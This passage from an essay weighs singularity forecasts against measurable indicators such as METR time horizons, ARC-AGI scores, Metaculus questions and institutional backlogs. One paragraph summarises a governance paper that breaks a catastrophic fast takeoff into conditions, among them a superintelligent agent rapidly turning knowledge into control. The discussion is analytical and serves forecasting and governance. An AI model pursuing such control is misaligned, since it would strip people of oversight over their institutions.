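Fisher and Severini think the dispute is only partly about technology. They say it depends on whether a machine can be intelligent in a way that people could recognise, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovations will keep outrunning bottlenecks. They doubt that anyone can answer these questions scientifically, and they place the heavier burden of argument on those who expect a transformation.

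They also criticise the expert surveys that more cautious books use in place of Kurzweil's curves. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom relied on a survey with a response rate of only 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend such conferences and to answer such surveys, so the result may partly reflect that belief rather than provide evidence for it.

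This warning is fair for forecasts about the next century but less convincing for shorter periods, because some forecasts from both sides have already been tested against evidence. Modis set his ceiling for internet use too low, and von Foerster overestimated population. Researchers can also measure whether innovations outpace bottlenecks in individual industries, even if no total exists for all of history.

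The economist John Quiggin argues from such differences between industries. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. He had waited six weeks for the book to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, although he could have downloaded shelves of text in minutes. Computing had advanced rapidly but transport had not, and he saw nothing in recent biotechnology to match penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

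The joke about fusion does not fit the best-known forecasts. Vinge has not moved his window since 1993, and Kurzweil has not moved his dates since 2005. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away when Quiggin wrote his review and is now three years away. Quiggin's point about uneven progress is stronger, and it counts against anyone who expects the whole economy to follow the curve for computer chips. It does not weaken the practice reading, because desynchronisation arises when some activities speed up and others do not. Quiggin's slow ship beside a fast download is a harmless example of this.

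### A warning without a date

Some people defend the word as a warning, which does not need a date. Wang called for a change of course in his post, and according to Giella he objected to colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. In The Week, the technology executive Robert Szczerba denies that AI has passed a point of no return, but says that AI as it is now already requires decisions about who controls it.

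A warning can be worth acting on without a date. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of D, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/D. For example, a measure that costs a hundredth of the loss is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. But choosing a precaution still requires a rough probability and a description of the loss, and a warning that applies equally in every year gives no reason to act this year rather than another.

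A stated trigger would solve the second problem. In Shivam's summary, the trigger in the July statement by AI company employees is automated research that begins to compound faster than institutions can track. This expresses the practice reading as a condition, but without a way to tell when it has been met.

### What forecasters measure instead

Researchers who want answers within a few years have mostly dropped the word "singularity". METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the agent completes at least half the time. Shivam reports that this horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026, a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months. METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is not far above the early 2026 figure.

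The horizon also leaves out most of what an institution needs to know. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time will complete five such tasks in a row about 3 per cent of the time, if its failures are independent, and few hospitals could use it without supervision. A longer horizon does not show whether anybody has given the agent work or can check what it has done.

Release dates are a weaker measure. According to figures in Shivam's article, Anthropic took 444 days to go from one leading model to the next, then 186, then 73. If each gap had stayed at about 0.4 times the previous one, infinitely many models would have appeared within another seven weeks, but the gaps averaged roughly 60 days in 2026. Companies also decide what to call a new model, so release dates are a poor guide to the generation times that Ord would like them to publish.

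Other forecasters write questions that specify what would settle them. On the website Metaculus, people forecast when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score well on sets of examination questions and programming problems. People can disagree about whether these are the right conditions, but they should be able to settle fairly quickly whether a system has met them.

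Scores on tests of this kind can rise quickly without settling whether AGI has been achieved. On the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, the company's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. François Chollet, who designed the test, wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI yet. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since released harder versions. Live Science reports that on 24 July 2026 the best model scored 30.2 per cent, while people generally score close to 100.

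Forecasters can also split a large claim into parts. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) starts from two definitions of a fast takeoff, Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" and Yudkowsky's "weeks or less", and divides a catastrophic fast takeoff into six conditions. These include that a superintelligent agent exists, that it has or quickly gains the knowledge it needs, and that it quickly turns this knowledge into control. Someone who doubts the forecast can then say which condition they doubt. However, all of these methods forecast a machine, and whether voters, judges or teachers can still do their work is a separate question.

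### Testing the practice reading

To test the practice reading, researchers would have to name a practice, a measure and a date. Backlogs are the simplest measure. Suppose that a regulator can decide 120 applications a month and receives 100, and that applications grow by 2 per cent a month. For nine months it has no backlog. After two years about 300 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits two and a half months. A year later more than 1,000 are waiting, and the delay is nearly nine months. A forecaster could claim that by the end of 2030 the typical wait at a named regulator will be longer than the products it judges stay on sale. Budget cuts can also cause backlogs, so the forecaster would need to count the cases that each official decides as well.

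For legislation, researchers could compare how long it takes to revise a rule with how long each version remains suitable. They could also count the laws that legislators amend or postpone before the laws first apply, as the European Union did with its duties for high-risk AI. A forecaster might claim that the share of new technology laws amended or postponed this early will double between the early 2020s and the early 2030s. A steady share would count against the forecast, while a rise would support it only in part, because legislators also postpone laws under pressure from companies.

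Researchers can use the skill scores described earlier to measure how far ahead forecasts stay accurate. The claim could be that, for questions of the same kind, the longest lead time at which forecasters clearly beat a simple rule will halve between 2025 and 2035. Researchers should score people and AI systems separately. If AI systems could still forecast as far ahead as before but unaided people could not, the future would still be predictable, but people would need AI to predict it.

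Mathematics already offers a case to watch. Tesla Mag reports that Alpöge's proof would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, and that he has not yet mastered all of it himself. At 50 pages a day, one person would need almost 14 years to read it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that for now people do not even know why the theorem is true. If understanding is part of the purpose of a proof, as many mathematicians think, this one has so far achieved only part of its purpose. One precedent is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. It has had a computer proof since 1976, and mathematics has not suffered. The thing to measure is how many important theorems machines have verified but nobody can explain, and whether people are explaining them faster than new ones appear.

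Several of these claims could come true without a singularity, because practices have always failed now and then. The term is useful only if many fail close together for a common reason. Suppose that researchers choose 20 practices in advance, and that in ordinary times each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year. They should expect about one failure in three years, and five or more would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A war or a pandemic could also cause such a cluster, so the researchers would still have to show, for each practice, that conditions had changed faster than people could learn.
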